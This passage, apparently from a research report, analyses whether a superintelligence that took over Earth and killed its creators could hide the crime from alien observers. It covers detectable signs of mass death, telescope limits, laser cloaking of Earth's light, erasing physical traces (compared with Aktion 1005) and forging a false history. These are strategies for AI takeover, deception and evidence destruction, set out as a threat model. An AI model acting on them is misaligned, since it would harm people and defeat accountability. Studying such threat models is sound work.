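| Deep Space Network signals to spacecraft | 65 light-years | 197 radio dishes, 1 hour |
| Laser signals to spacecraft | 5.9 light-years | Keck II telescope, 10 hours |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air | 5.7 light-years | 6-meter space telescope, 300 hours |
| Mobile-phone leakage | 4.0 light-years | 197 radio dishes, 1 hour |
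| Voyager-class transmitter | 0.97 light-years | 197 radio dishes, 1 hour |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years | 6-meter space telescope, 300 hours |
| Hong Kong's excess heat | 30 AU | James Webb Space Telescope, 3 hours |
| Space station crossing the Sun | 1.3 AU | 4-meter solar telescope, 0.4 seconds |

Earth's radar is harder to detect from other stars than the radar figure suggests. Planetary radar is a narrow beam that astronomers bounce off asteroids and planets, and *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) points out that most of it goes out in the plane of the planets' orbits, so it misses most stars. Astronomers also use it rarely. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) mentions one scientist who transmitted for about 85 hours in 20 years. No radar signal has traveled anywhere near 12,000 light-years, because the transmitters are only decades old.

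Apart from beams that humans aim at something, nothing in the table can be detected from more than 5.7 light-years away, and the only star system that close is Alpha Centauri. The phone leakage becomes undetectable just short of that system's nearest star. A receiver's range grows only with the square root of its sensitivity, so to pick up our phones from 1,000 light-years away, 250 times as far, an observer would need 62,500 times the sensitivity, or about 12 million dishes instead of 197. A civilization with a whole planet's industry could probably build that many. The 6-meter telescope in the table is NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory. *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) includes nitrogen dioxide, city lights and large artificial structures among the signs that astronomers might look for on other planets.

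An observer 1,000 light-years away would receive the combined radio signal of Earth's phone towers rather than individual conversations. *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) cites an older finding that individual radio and television signals could reveal how fast Earth turns, where its transmitters are and perhaps something about its culture. A sudden change, such as the whole phone network going quiet within a week, would be more useful to someone investigating a takeover.

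Silence has other explanations, though. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten possible futures for Earth over 1,000 years, allowing civilization to collapse and recover. In the least stable future, civilization was active only about 38% of the time. The recovery times are assumptions, but a quiet planet could clearly have survivors who are rebuilding. An agent might also make an inhabited planet quiet by replacing radio with cables, or keep radio towers running after everyone had died.

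### Whether a mass death would show

*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley-James, 2015) describes how a civilization's self-destruction would look from another star. A misaligned superintelligence could kill by most of the same means.

A full nuclear exchange would begin with a flash of gamma rays. From about 8 AU away, between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, the flash would look as bright as a relatively nearby gamma-ray burst, an enormous explosion in another galaxy. For anyone outside the solar system to detect it, the bombs would need at least a billion times the energy. The fallout would ionize the upper air and make its green oxygen glow about ten times as bright as usual for several years. Long-lived radioactive atoms in the air, which *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) lists among possible signs of nuclear activity,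 might outlast the glow. The explosions would also damage the ozone layer, which shows in a planet's spectrum, but dust from the blasts would hide much of the evidence. An asteroid impact raises dust too, so Stevens and colleagues think an observer would need several separate signs in quick succession to be sure of a nuclear war.

An engineered disease would leave even less to see. Bacteria that break down the dead release methanethiol, a sulfur gas with only biological sources, and some of it turns into ethane. If every human died at once, an observer would have about a year to detect these gases. Even that seems too long, because the calculation assumes 560 million tonnes of dry human matter, or nearly 80 kilograms per person before adding any water. If the disease killed all other animals as well, the gases would keep forming for about 30 years and would be much easier to detect.

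One of the longest-lasting signs would be artificial dust covering the planet. In the "grey goo" scenario, microscopic machines copy themselves using living things as raw material, and they might convert a quarter of Earth's biomass into this dust within weeks. Packed grains cast shadows on one another, and the shadows disappear when the light comes from directly behind the observer, so the planet would brighten sharply at one point in its orbit. The Moon brightens by around 40% in this way. Rain and rivers would need several thousand years to carry the dust to the seabed. Stevens and colleagues compare seven kinds of destruction, and this is the only one they treat solely as a sign of a dead civilization.

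Pollution is more ambiguous. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which come almost entirely from industry, could remain detectable for 10 to 100,000 years, depending on the type. An observer who found the long-lived ones without the short-lived ones could infer that production had stopped. But the producers might have died or cleaned up their industry. Stevens and colleagues also mention that they might have gone through a technological singularity, a runaway technological advance that turns a civilization into something else. An alien looking at Earth after a takeover would face these three explanations and could not tell from the gases alone which was right.

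Blowing Earth apart would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in several days. An observer might notice if it was watching at the time, but afterward it would find only a ring of rubble, much like the debris of a natural collision between planets.

### How much a perfect telescope could see

A more advanced observer would have better telescopes, but no engineering gets around the fact that light is a wave. When a mirror focuses light from a single point, the waves overlap and blur the point into a small disk. For a mirror of diameter D and light of wavelength λ, the disk has an angular radius of about 1.22 λ/D, so a wider mirror gives a sharper image. Two points a distance x apart on a planet at distance d lie an angle x/d apart on the sky. The telescope can separate them if this angle is at least as large as the blur, which means that it needs a diameter of

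D ≈ 1.22 λd/x

Seeing details 1,000 kilometers across on a planet 100 light-years away, in green light (550 nanometers), requires a mirror about 630 kilometers wide. Seeing one-kilometer details requires a mirror 630,000 kilometers wide, which is more than the distance to the Moon. Seeing one-meter details requires a mirror 4.2 AU wide, which is wider than the orbit of Mars. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, surveyed the conventional methods and found all of them at least a hundred times too weak to produce even a ten-by-ten-pixel map of an Earth-like planet 33 light-years away.

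The mirror doesn't have to be in one piece, since many small telescopes spread over the same width can combine their light. But together they must still catch enough of it. Turyshev calculates that a fully lit Earth 33 light-years away would send each square meter of telescope 7.84 × 10⁻⁴ photons per second for every nanometer of wavelength. Dividing by the area of Earth's disk, 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square meters, gives the share that comes from one sunlit square meter. At 100 light-years the light is 9.4 times fainter, and the visible band is about 300 nanometers wide, so the total is

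7.84 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ (1.28 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 9.4 × 300 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ photons per second

A telescope with one square meter of mirror would catch a photon from that patch of ground once every 160 million years.

Calculating from the sunlight that hits the patch gives the same answer. About 1.5 × 10²¹ visible photons strike the patch every second, and it reflects a little over a third of them. At 100 light-years, the reflected photons are as sparse as if they were spread evenly over 2.8 × 10³⁶ square meters, so each square meter of telescope receives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ photons per second.

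To catch one photon a second from each square meter of ground, the observer would need mirrors with ten times the surface area of Earth. Measuring the brightness of a square meter to within 10% would take about 100 photons, or nearly two minutes of light, and a person on foot can cover more than a hundred meters in that time. Such an array could map fields and buildings through gaps in the clouds, but it could not follow people. A solid mirror 4.2 AU wide could follow them, because it would catch 60 million photons a second from each square meter.

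All this assumes a nearby observer. In the earlier example of two civilizations that meet after 600 million years, light from the takeover takes 400 million years to reach the nearest outposts. An observer there would need a telescope 17,000 kilometers wide, wider than Earth, to see Earth and the Sun as separate dots, and one 270 light-years wide to see details of one meter.

### Using a star as a lens

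An observer can use a star as the main lens of a telescope. The Sun's gravity bends light that passes close to it, and rays from opposite sides of the Sun meet at distances beyond about 548 AU. A spacecraft at such a distance, exactly opposite a distant planet, would record the planet's light as a greatly brightened ring around the Sun. For an Earth-sized planet about 100 light-years away, the image would be 1.3 kilometers wide. The spacecraft would have to move across the image, measure the ring's brightness at thousands of points and reconstruct a picture from the measurements. Aliens could use their own star the same way to observe Earth.

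*Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (Turyshev, 2026) gives the smallest angle the Sun's gravitational lens can resolve as about 0.38 λ/b, where λ is the wavelength and b is how far from the Sun's center the light passes. For light that grazes the Sun's surface, this is roughly 300 meters at 100 light-years. Light that passed farther out would give a sharper image if it came to a focus, but gravity bends it less, and the rays that could resolve one meter at 100 light-years would never meet.

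Estimates for actual missions have become more modest. Turyshev, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet*, expected kilometer-scale detail out to 100 light-years. The next phase of the study, *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet* (2020), gave 10 kilometers at about that distance. *Resolved imaging of exoplanets with the solar gravitational lens* (2022) estimated that a million-pixel image of an Earth-like planet at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, would take about 14 months. That works out to about 13 kilometers per pixel. In his 2026 simulation, Turyshev added clouds, navigation errors and the glare of the Sun's outer atmosphere, and recovered details of 200 to 230 kilometers at 98 light-years. The result is coarse partly because his grid could not show much finer detail. One spacecraft would need 341 days of observation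 for a single map, and about 15 years for one that removes the clouds.

At a resolution of 200 kilometers, an alien could make out continents but not cities. It would also have to choose Earth in advance, because to observe a different star, its spacecraft would have to travel a very long way to get opposite that star.

### Probes in the solar system

A probe that is already here avoids both limits, because it is close enough for a small mirror to give sharp images and collect plenty of light. From 1,000 kilometers above the ground, a mirror 67 centimeters wide can resolve one meter. From the Moon, the mirror would have to be 260 meters wide to resolve the same detail. A probe could also listen to broadcasts, so it is the only kind of distant observer likely to learn what humans say about their own lives.

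Humans might well have overlooked an alien probe. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that the most powerful radar ever built could have detected a reflective balloon 41 meters wide only out to 0.145 AU. A superintelligence could search much more thoroughly, and if it found a probe, it would control whatever data the probe had not yet sent home. A small probe might not have sent much. Turyshev estimates that one weighing a few grams, flying past a planet 4.2 light-years from its base, could return only a few bits per second. A larger one that had been here for thousands of years would presumably have a better transmitter. There is no evidence that any such probe exists, so an advocate of the reputation argument can only say that the superintelligence cannot rule one out.

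### What no telescope settles

Heat might indirectly reveal human extinction. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) puts humanity's power use at about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight. If an agent's machines used as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight, Earth would radiate twice as much heat as it does now, and its surface would average about 70°C. An alien could measure this and conclude that nobody was living outdoors. It could conclude the same if the agent dismantled the planet for materials.

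A distant observer could not conclude that the humans were dead. They might be living in sealed habitats elsewhere, or as uploads, people whose minds run as programs made from brain scans. In its discussion of trade between galaxies, Forethought notes that a computer running hedonium, computation designed to produce as much happiness as possible, would plausibly look about the same from space as one running uploads. The heat a computer gives off depends on how much power it uses, not on whether the program is a contented person, a miserable one or an engineering calculation. The observed heat would therefore be about equally likely in each case, a likelihood ratio of about 1.

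A telescope could reveal only slightly more about biological people. Images with one-meter detail would show whether someone was still plowing fields and mending roofs, but robots could do both. The images might reveal a prison camp's fences and watchtowers, but a superintelligence that can track everyone needs neither. They wouldn't show whether the inhabitants are content or why the superintelligence keeps them. Even genuine signs can be interpreted in very different ways. Sheikh and colleagues remark that an alien who watched nitrogen dioxide and CFCs build up in our air might see reckless industry or a deliberate effort to remodel the planet.

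### Faking the view

An agent that controls the solar system can decide what Earth looks like from other stars. The signs in the table all come from machines such as phone towers, street lamps and exhaust pipes, which can keep producing them after everyone is gone. Sheikh and colleagues put the peak phone signal at 4 gigawatts, so a handful of large power stations could power enough radio transmission to make Earth still seem inhabited.

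The agent could also alter the light from Earth. Astronomers find many planets by watching for transits, the slight dimming when a planet crosses in front of its star. Kipping and Teachey (2016), in *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets*, proposed hiding a transit by shining a laser at the observer to replace the missing starlight. Hiding Earth from a telescope like NASA's Kepler would take a peak power of about 30 megawatts for about 10 hours a year. Hiding it at all wavelengths would take about 250 megawatts and a large array of tunable lasers. Hiding only the signs of oxygen and ozone, which would make a living planet look lifeless, would take just 160 kilowatts. Kipping and Teachey add that lasers could in principle imitate a wide range of other atmospheres. An agent might use them to hide a mass death by filling in the absorption lines of gases from decaying bodies.

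Deceiving a million star systems would take less than half a percent of the power humanity uses now, at the average of 87 kilowatts per target that Kipping and Teachey calculate. But the agent would have to know where the telescopes are, because at 33 light-years the beam is only about a tenth of an AU wide and could miss a telescope elsewhere in the same planetary system. The Sun's wobble from Earth's gravity would also reveal Earth even if its transits were hidden, and a direct image of the planet would contradict a faked atmosphere. An observer who had recorded earlier transits would notice if they stopped, so the agent would do better to keep Earth looking as it always had.

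A laser cannot alter light that has already left Earth, because its beam travels at the same speed and arrives later. Observers therefore receive unaltered light up to the moment when the agent takes control of what leaves Earth, but that light may show little of the crime. An observer who relies on transits sees Earth for about half a day each year, so an agent that had its lasers ready before the next transit could keep everything after the takeover out of that observer's data. An observer who watched all year would have more evidence after a nuclear war than after a quick engineered disease, which would leave at most a year of faint gases. Once the agent controls Earth's outgoing light as well as its archives, agreement between two distant telescopes does not rule out forgery, because both may be receiving the same forged light.

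## Whether traces of the past can be erased

The judged agent cannot call back light that has left Earth. But most evidence of how it treated its creators would be on the ground, in soil, bones, buildings and disks, and it would have as long as it liked to deal with those. Erasing this evidence could mean destroying the information in principle, so that nothing anywhere still depends on what happened. As far as physicists know, this cannot happen to ordinary matter. Erasing could also mean leaving the information in a form that nobody can read, which happens constantly without anybody trying.

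### Information moves but does not vanish

Under the known laws for particles, the exact state of a closed system today determines its state yesterday as well as its state tomorrow, so two different pasts can never lead to exactly the same present. Physicists call this the conservation of information. If someone burns a book, the exact state of the smoke, ash and heat still determines what the text was.

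Hiding a quantum state in the relation between two things does not get around this. A one-time pad can hide an ordinary message that way. It is a cipher that combines the message with a random key of the same length. Neither the key nor the coded text contains any of the message on its own, but together they give all of it. Braunstein and Pati proved in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations* that nobody can hide an arbitrary quantum state this way between an object and its surroundings. If a process leaves the object with no sign of its original state, the whole of that state has moved into the surroundings. This result, the no-hiding theorem, covers burning, scrambling and heating, and it holds approximately when the process leaves a little behind. According to *Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017), someone who had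 all of the surroundings but not the object could in principle restore what was lost.

Black holes may be an exception. Stephen Hawking calculated that they evaporate into featureless radiation, and Braunstein and Pati show that either his calculation or the conservation of information must fail. Either way, evidence thrown into a black hole would be out of reach for long enough to serve the agent's purposes, because a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate.

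The theorem is of little use to an investigator, because "all of the surroundings" means the exact state of nearly every particle that the evidence has affected. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett (2009), in *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past, and the Birth and Death of Complexity*, points out that once information is thoroughly scrambled, anyone who holds less than half of the result has almost no information about the original. Most of the result leaves Earth as heat, which carries about 10³⁰ bits of randomness into the sky from each square meter of the planet every year. New rock can store only about 10²³ lasting bits per square meter per year. (Bennett's slide has 10²², but the inputs he lists multiply to 10²³.) That is ample room for a film of the whole surface in millimeter detail, but somebody would have to write the film there, because rock does not record one by itself.

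Bennett's example of information dispersed this way is the pattern of raindrops in a dried riverbed that nobody photographed. An alien could in theory recover the pattern from Earth's heat, but it would have to capture more than half of everything the pattern had dispersed into, so a telescope would not be enough.

The same reasoning applies to people. In *Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa*, Bennett asks whether any evidence remains on Earth of what happened to Hoffa, the American union leader who disappeared in 1975. Bennett's slides include a recipe for leaving none, in which the killer cremates the body, lets the smoke and heat escape, dissolves the ashes, pours the liquid into the sea and tells nobody. The killer also arranges to die and be disposed of in the same way, because memories are physical traces too. A superintelligence that killed all eight billion people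 could use this recipe to erase the evidence.

### Why events leave many copies

Investigators mostly succeed because events leave many copies of the same information. Physicists study this under the name quantum Darwinism. When sunlight scatters off a grain of dust, the direction of each scattered photon depends slightly on where the grain is. A small batch of photons is enough to work out the grain's position, and another batch would do equally well. *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (Riedel and Zurek, 2010) estimates that a grain one micrometer across leaves about 100 million copies of its position in the light after one microsecond in sunlight.

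That figure is too high, because each copy needs at least one photon and only about 5,000 photons of sunlight strike so small a grain in a microsecond. *Redundant Records of the Past* (Strasberg, 2026) notes that the formula assumes an object much smaller than the wavelength of light, which for visible light means smaller than a virus. But the copies accumulate in proportion to time, so there would still be 100 million within a few hundredths of a second, and nobody could collect them all.

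Not every event leaves copies that travel. Riedel and Zurek found that light arriving equally from all directions would carry away no copies at all. Bennett illustrates this with a pottery kiln, where the pots can't be seen by the kiln's own glow and become visible only when someone shines a light in. Under a roof, the copies hit the walls within a fraction of a microsecond and turn into heat, so an agent that wanted to leave few readable copies of a massacre could commit it indoors. Even copies that escape may be useless. Strasberg calculates that much of the information in light scattered from tiny objects sits in shifts too small for any human eye to detect, and concludes that many copies are necessary but not sufficient for observers to agree on what happened.

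### Whether many traces must survive

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) made the much stronger claim that erasing every trace of an event would take many miracles of different kinds. He imagined President Nixon pressing the nuclear button, after which a small miracle stops the signal in the wire. No war follows, but the button has a fingerprint on it, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warmer, the bottle holds less gin, and light is carrying the image of Nixon's finger out of the window. Removing all these traces would take many more miracles, and they would have to differ in kind because a magnetized tape needs different treatment from a sweaty fingertip.

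Lewis concluded that later traces overdetermine earlier events, meaning that an event leaves many separate sets of traces, each of which, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that the event took place. He called this the asymmetry of overdetermination because causes seldom overdetermine their effects nearly as much. If a trace might be fake, he thought, one could add to the set the traces showing that nobody had the means to fake it.

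*Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland 2002) uses the asymmetry to defend geology and paleontology against the charge that they cannot test claims about events they cannot repeat. The asteroid that struck Earth 65 million years ago left iridium, shocked quartz, tiny glass beads and soot, and scientists would have been confident of the impact even without the iridium. Cleland compares such research to detective work. A perfect crime is hard to commit because the criminal must erase each trace separately, and sweeping up flakes of skin does not remove the footprints.

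If Cleland is right that each trace must be erased separately, the agent will find it hard to erase them all. Suppose that a massacre leaves 1,000 readable traces and the agent has a one in a thousand chance of overlooking each. The chance that it finds them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To keep its overall failure rate below the one in ten thousand of the earlier example, its chance of overlooking each trace would have to be below about one in ten million.

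Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* showed that Lewis's guarantee does not follow from the laws of motion. In its example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If the laws are run backward from the exact state of the world at 8:05, the egg uncooks and leaps into its shell, which requires a precisely coordinated push from the pan and the air. If a few molecules in the pan are shifted first, the coordination fails and the disruption spreads. The egg then stays in the pan and, further back in time, cools and rots. Played forward, this is a lawful history in which a rotten egg slowly turns into a fried egg that nobody cracked. Gretta's memory of cracking it and a neighbor's videotape still exist at 8:05, but both are false.

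Such histories are extremely improbable, and no agent could arrange one. Defending Lewis against Elga, the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn replied that the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder grows, should count as a law too, and an egg that un-rots breaks it. This repair seems reasonable. But it makes the abundance of traces depend on how matter typically behaves, and a crime scene cleaned with a planet's worth of machinery is not a typical case.

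Lewis's traces also may not be useful to a detective. He said that most of them would be too small, scattered or complicated for a human to read, as the heat from Hoffa's cremation would be. Cleland accepts that traces fade and may disappear altogether. Her best examples come from nature, where nobody is trying to hide the evidence. The criminal in her example removes traces one at a time, and sweeping up skin doesn't remove footprints. Burning down the house would remove both. The fire would leave its own traces, but they may contain no information about the murder.

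An agent erasing traces of the past can't know how good later instruments will be. Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs* reports that scientists assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive in fossils, until the pigment melanin turned out to be identifiable in some of them. If the agent removed only the traces it could detect, others might later detect the rest, so destroying everything in bulk would be safer for the agent.

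### The energy needed

Erasing information has a minimum energy cost, known as Landauer's bound. As Bennett (2002), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains, wiping a bit must increase the disorder of something else, usually by heating it. The least heat per bit is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about 27°C, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

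In a 2009 talk, Bennett put the digital data that humans captured each year at about 10²¹ bits. Erasing a year's worth would take at least 2.9 joules, enough to lift a kilogram by 30 centimeters. If the archive were a thousand times larger and the agent's equipment needed a billion times the minimum energy, the total would be 2.9 × 10¹² joules, which a large power station produces in about 50 minutes.

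Even erasing the traces in the ground would not take much energy. At Bennett's density of one bit per cubic nanometer, the top 10 kilometers of Earth's crust hold about 5 × 10⁴⁵ bits. Erasing them would take at least 1.5 × 10²⁵ joules, about as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in four years. Melting the rock, the obvious method in practice, would take over a thousand times as much, roughly what the Sun gives off in a minute.

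So a superintelligence that can use even a small part of the Sun's output has enough energy to erase the traces, but it would still have to find every copy. Melting the Earth's crust would destroy the copies there without a search, but it wouldn't affect copies elsewhere, including the light that left Earth before the superintelligence took control.

### What time erases

Traces of the past may disappear without the agent doing anything. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether we could tell if an industrial civilization had existed on Earth many millions of years before ours, though they strongly doubt that one did. If such a civilization were more than about four million years old, they think we would have little chance of finding its objects or fossils of its members. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can examine rock of that age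 in a far smaller share of it. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev desert, is about 1.8 million years old.

Fossils are rare in any case. Strasberg cites an estimate that people have recovered between one in 80 million and one in 16,000 of the tyrannosaurs that ever lived. At those rates, eight billion human skeletons would yield between 100 and 500,000 finds.

Chemical traces last longer. Our own period will probably appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimeters thick, though *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives about one centimeter. The layer would show a shift in carbon isotopes, spikes in metals, a jump in temperature and a wave of extinctions. Natural events have left much the same signs. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by 5–7°C and levels of several metals spiked. Plastics and synthetic chemicals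 would be better evidence of industry, but nobody knows how long they stay detectable in sediment. A large nuclear war would leave plutonium-244 and curium-247, which have half-lives of 80.8 million and 15 million years.

If the agent had left the planet alone, a visitor arriving after the million years of this report's opening scenario could therefore expect to find plenty of evidence that humans had existed, but would have more trouble learning how they died out. Schmidt and Frank doubt that geologists can resolve the start of an ancient event to within a few centuries, and the end of one would be no easier, so death in a week would look the same as a gentle decline over ten generations.

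If contact takes hundreds of millions of years, as Hanson's team expects, much less evidence will remain. Schmidt and Frank note that the ocean floor recycles itself, so its oldest sediment today is about 170 million years old. After 600 million years, only about 0.6% of the plutonium-244 would be left, and practically none of the curium.

The Moon preserves things far better, because it has no air, running water or moving plates. Micrometeorites wear down exposed lunar rock by about a millimeter in a million years, and some of the surface is more than three billion years old. The metal bodies of the Apollo landers could remain recognizable for many millions of years. Other airless bodies, such as asteroids, would keep a buried object at least as well. But humans have left things at only a few dozen places on the Moon, and the agent would have maps of them all. Those objects show that humans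 once visited, but they would reveal how the agent treated humans only if some people were living there at the time.

### If the agent dismantles Earth

A superintelligence that wanted raw materials might take the whole planet apart, destroying the sediment layer, the graves and the archives. A later observer who analyzed the superintelligence's machines might find leftover plutonium or enriched uranium and infer that somebody had once run reactors. The observer could perhaps also work out from the Moon, if it was still there, that a planet was missing, but could not learn from any of this whether the inhabitants had died or moved.

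An agent that dismantles Earth for its atoms needs no extra work to hide a crime, because the dismantling also destroys the evidence there. An observer can't treat this destruction as a sign of guilt, as it might a shredded file, because an agent that had first moved everyone to comfortable habitats might have wanted the atoms too. But the observer could reasonably ask why such an agent had kept no better proof that it moved them.

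### Aktion 1005

From 1942 to 1944, Nazi Germany tried to erase the physical evidence of its mass murders. The SS officer Paul Blobel led the operation, which was known by a file number as Aktion 1005. Squads of prisoners, most of them Jews, dug up mass graves in occupied eastern Europe and burned the bodies on pyres built from timber and railway rails. They crushed the bones, scattered the ash, and leveled and replanted the ground. The guards usually shot the prisoners afterward. The SS also tore down the buildings and planted trees at Treblinka, Sobibor and Belzec, camps where it had murdered well over a million people.

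The Germans burned a great many of their victims' bodies to conceal the killings, but this hid almost nothing. At Babi Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where Germans had shot 33,771 Jews in two days in 1941, the prisoners forced to burn the corpses broke out one night in September 1943, and more than a dozen survived to describe the work. The killing squads had also reported their totals to Berlin, where officials sent copies to dozens of offices. American investigators found a set of these reports after the war, and prosecutors used it to convict Paul Blobel, who had led the burning operation. The Americans hanged him in 1951.

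British codebreakers intercepted a January 1943 telegram that reported 1,274,166 arrivals at four camps up to the end of 1942. They did not realize what it meant, and historians did not notice it in a London archive until 2000. Archaeologists also found evidence underground. In the late 1990s they located 33 mass graves at Belzec by drilling a grid of cores, and in 2014 others uncovered the foundations of the Sobibor gas chambers.

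Blobel failed partly because he had too little time. He started after much of the killing was over, there were far too many graves, and the Red Army reached many of them before he did. A superintelligence that had won would have no such deadline. It would not need prisoners to do the digging, and machines it fully controlled would not escape and testify, though a sub-agent whose goals had drifted might. It could also carry out a massacre without sending death totals to dozens of offices.

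The pits survived because burning the bodies didn't restore the soil. Disturbed soil would still expose an agent that cleaned up grave by grave, as Blobel did, but not one that melted the crust or dismantled the planet. Blobel's enemies also ended up with the sites and the files, whereas nobody would take Earth from the agent for a very long time, if ever.

The British intercept is harder to dismiss. Blobel could not have burned a telegram in London even if he had known about it, and the agent likewise could not destroy a copy beyond its reach. But few copies would be beyond its reach. It could overtake the five spacecraft that humans have sent out of the solar system, which left too early to have recorded a takeover anyway, but it could not overtake light that had already left Earth.

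## Whether a false past can be fabricated

An agent that has erased its record still needs a false past if it wants to convince observers that it behaved well. Suppose it killed everyone in the first week and wants visitors to believe that humans lived contentedly on Earth for another 300 years and then uploaded their minds to computers. It has to produce a present that fits this story in every way a visitor can check.

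Physics doesn't rule out a perfect forgery. Bennett (2018) points out in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* that no measurement can distinguish two ways of preparing the same quantum state. If a superintelligence put all the matter on Earth into a state that could have resulted from a history in which it treated its creators well, nobody could expose the forgery by inspecting Earth.

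The agent would first have to work out what the world would look like if the false past had happened, which is hard because every event affects many things at once. A human child has about 70 new mutations, so a person ten generations after the takeover should carry about 700 that nobody had before it. The isotopes in spent reactor fuel should match the fuel's age, and satellites should be where 300 years of orbits would have taken them. Stairs should be worn by feet, and the slang in a letter should match the slang in other letters from the same decade. If the agent moves one satellite launch by a year, it has to change the orbit, the factory's accounts, the scorching on the launch pad and the diaries of everyone who watched.

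Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, illustrates such agreements with two newspaper dispensers in the same city. They contain the same words because their papers came from the same press, although nothing has passed between the dispensers. A forger has to deliberately add the correlations that a true history produces without effort, and a visitor may notice if it forgets one.

Erasing evidence requires much less knowledge than forging it. To forge a bone, the agent has to know what a visitor will expect to find in it, but it can destroy a bone by melting the crust without knowing what the bone would have revealed. The agent can make forgery easier by erasing first. If it dismantles Earth and shows visitors a single new habitat with a small archive, it has far less to keep consistent.

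### Logical depth

Some things are hard to fake because they take a long time to make. Bennett formalized this idea in 1988 as logical depth. His abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), defines an object's depth as the time a standard universal computer needs to generate it from a random input, meaning one with no pattern that would let it be shortened. The input has to be random because one that could be shortened contains unnecessary assumptions, which makes it a less plausible account of how the object arose.

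A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a tiny program can print it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow too, because its shortest description is the record itself, and copying that out is quick. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can compute them if it runs long enough. They may therefore be deep, though nobody has proved it.

Bennett's full definition allows for unlikely shortcuts. Imagine running random programs on the computer, so that each extra bit of length makes a program half as likely to come up. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

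Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

With b = 20, the quick ways of producing x make up less than a millionth of the total probability. An observer can therefore become very confident that an object has a long history, but never certain. Physicists discuss an extreme case in which random heat motion assembles a working brain with false memories, but this would take far too long for a forger to wait for it.

Under Bennett's slow-growth law, a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. This is a theorem about computers, and *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) proves it more directly than earlier work did. Bennett illustrates the physical version with a flask of sterile broth. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the broth to turn into bacteria, but nobody expects this to happen quickly. Adding one bacterium makes the contents far more complex, and its descendants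 soon fill the flask but add little further complexity.

The agent's equivalent of that bacterium is its collection of human genomes, libraries and cities, all genuine up to the takeover. In a blog post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett notes that copying an object barely changes its depth, and he also defines depth relative to something one already has. The difficulty of this forgery therefore depends on the computation needed to produce 300 false years from the genuine archives, which could be far less than it took to produce the archives from bare rock.

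Depth also doesn't measure everything that makes an object hard to fake. Old rocks contain isotope ratios that reveal their age, but Bennett considers them shallow because a computer can quickly simulate their uneventful aging. The agent could easily calculate the right ratios, but manufacturing the atoms would be an engineering problem. Pieces of broken glass fit together exactly, yet one hammer blow can make them, so a perfect match between two pieces of evidence may also be quick to produce.

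A deep object can also come from a different history than the one it seems to support. Bennett once argued that the pull-tab of a beer can is nearly as deep as the civilization that made it, since nothing much simpler would plausibly produce one. A pull-tab that the agent kept from before the takeover would be just as deep, but it wouldn't show that the civilization continued afterward.

Observers couldn't use depth as a routine test either. Proving that an object is deep takes exponential effort, and no general method can prove that an object is shallow.

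### Running the missing centuries

The slow-growth law limits computing steps, not years. An agent that simulates human society a million times faster than real life can simulate 300 years in under three hours. In the report's opening scenario, the agent has a million years, so even at real-life speed it could simulate those 300 years more than 3,000 times.

To forge convincing letters and diaries, the agent might have to simulate the people who supposedly wrote them. If simulated people have experiences, the agent would have created a population that really lived through those 300 years, though inside a computer. The archive would describe their lives accurately but falsely present them as the people the agent killed or their descendants. An observer that wants to know whether the agent betrays those who trust it would still care about the killing. One that only wants to know how the agent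 treats minds in its power might be partly reassured, but it should be cautious, because the agent could have run a thousand such societies and kept the archive of the happiest.

It is unclear whether a convincing archive requires people to have lived through the events it describes. Language models already write plausible family letters about events no family lived through, and visitors would see only the letters, not the thoughts behind them. The slow-growth law doesn't settle this, because nobody knows the fastest way to compute three centuries of letters. A forger that finds a shortcut can make the archive without creating anyone to live through those centuries, whether well or badly.

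### The responses of billions of minds

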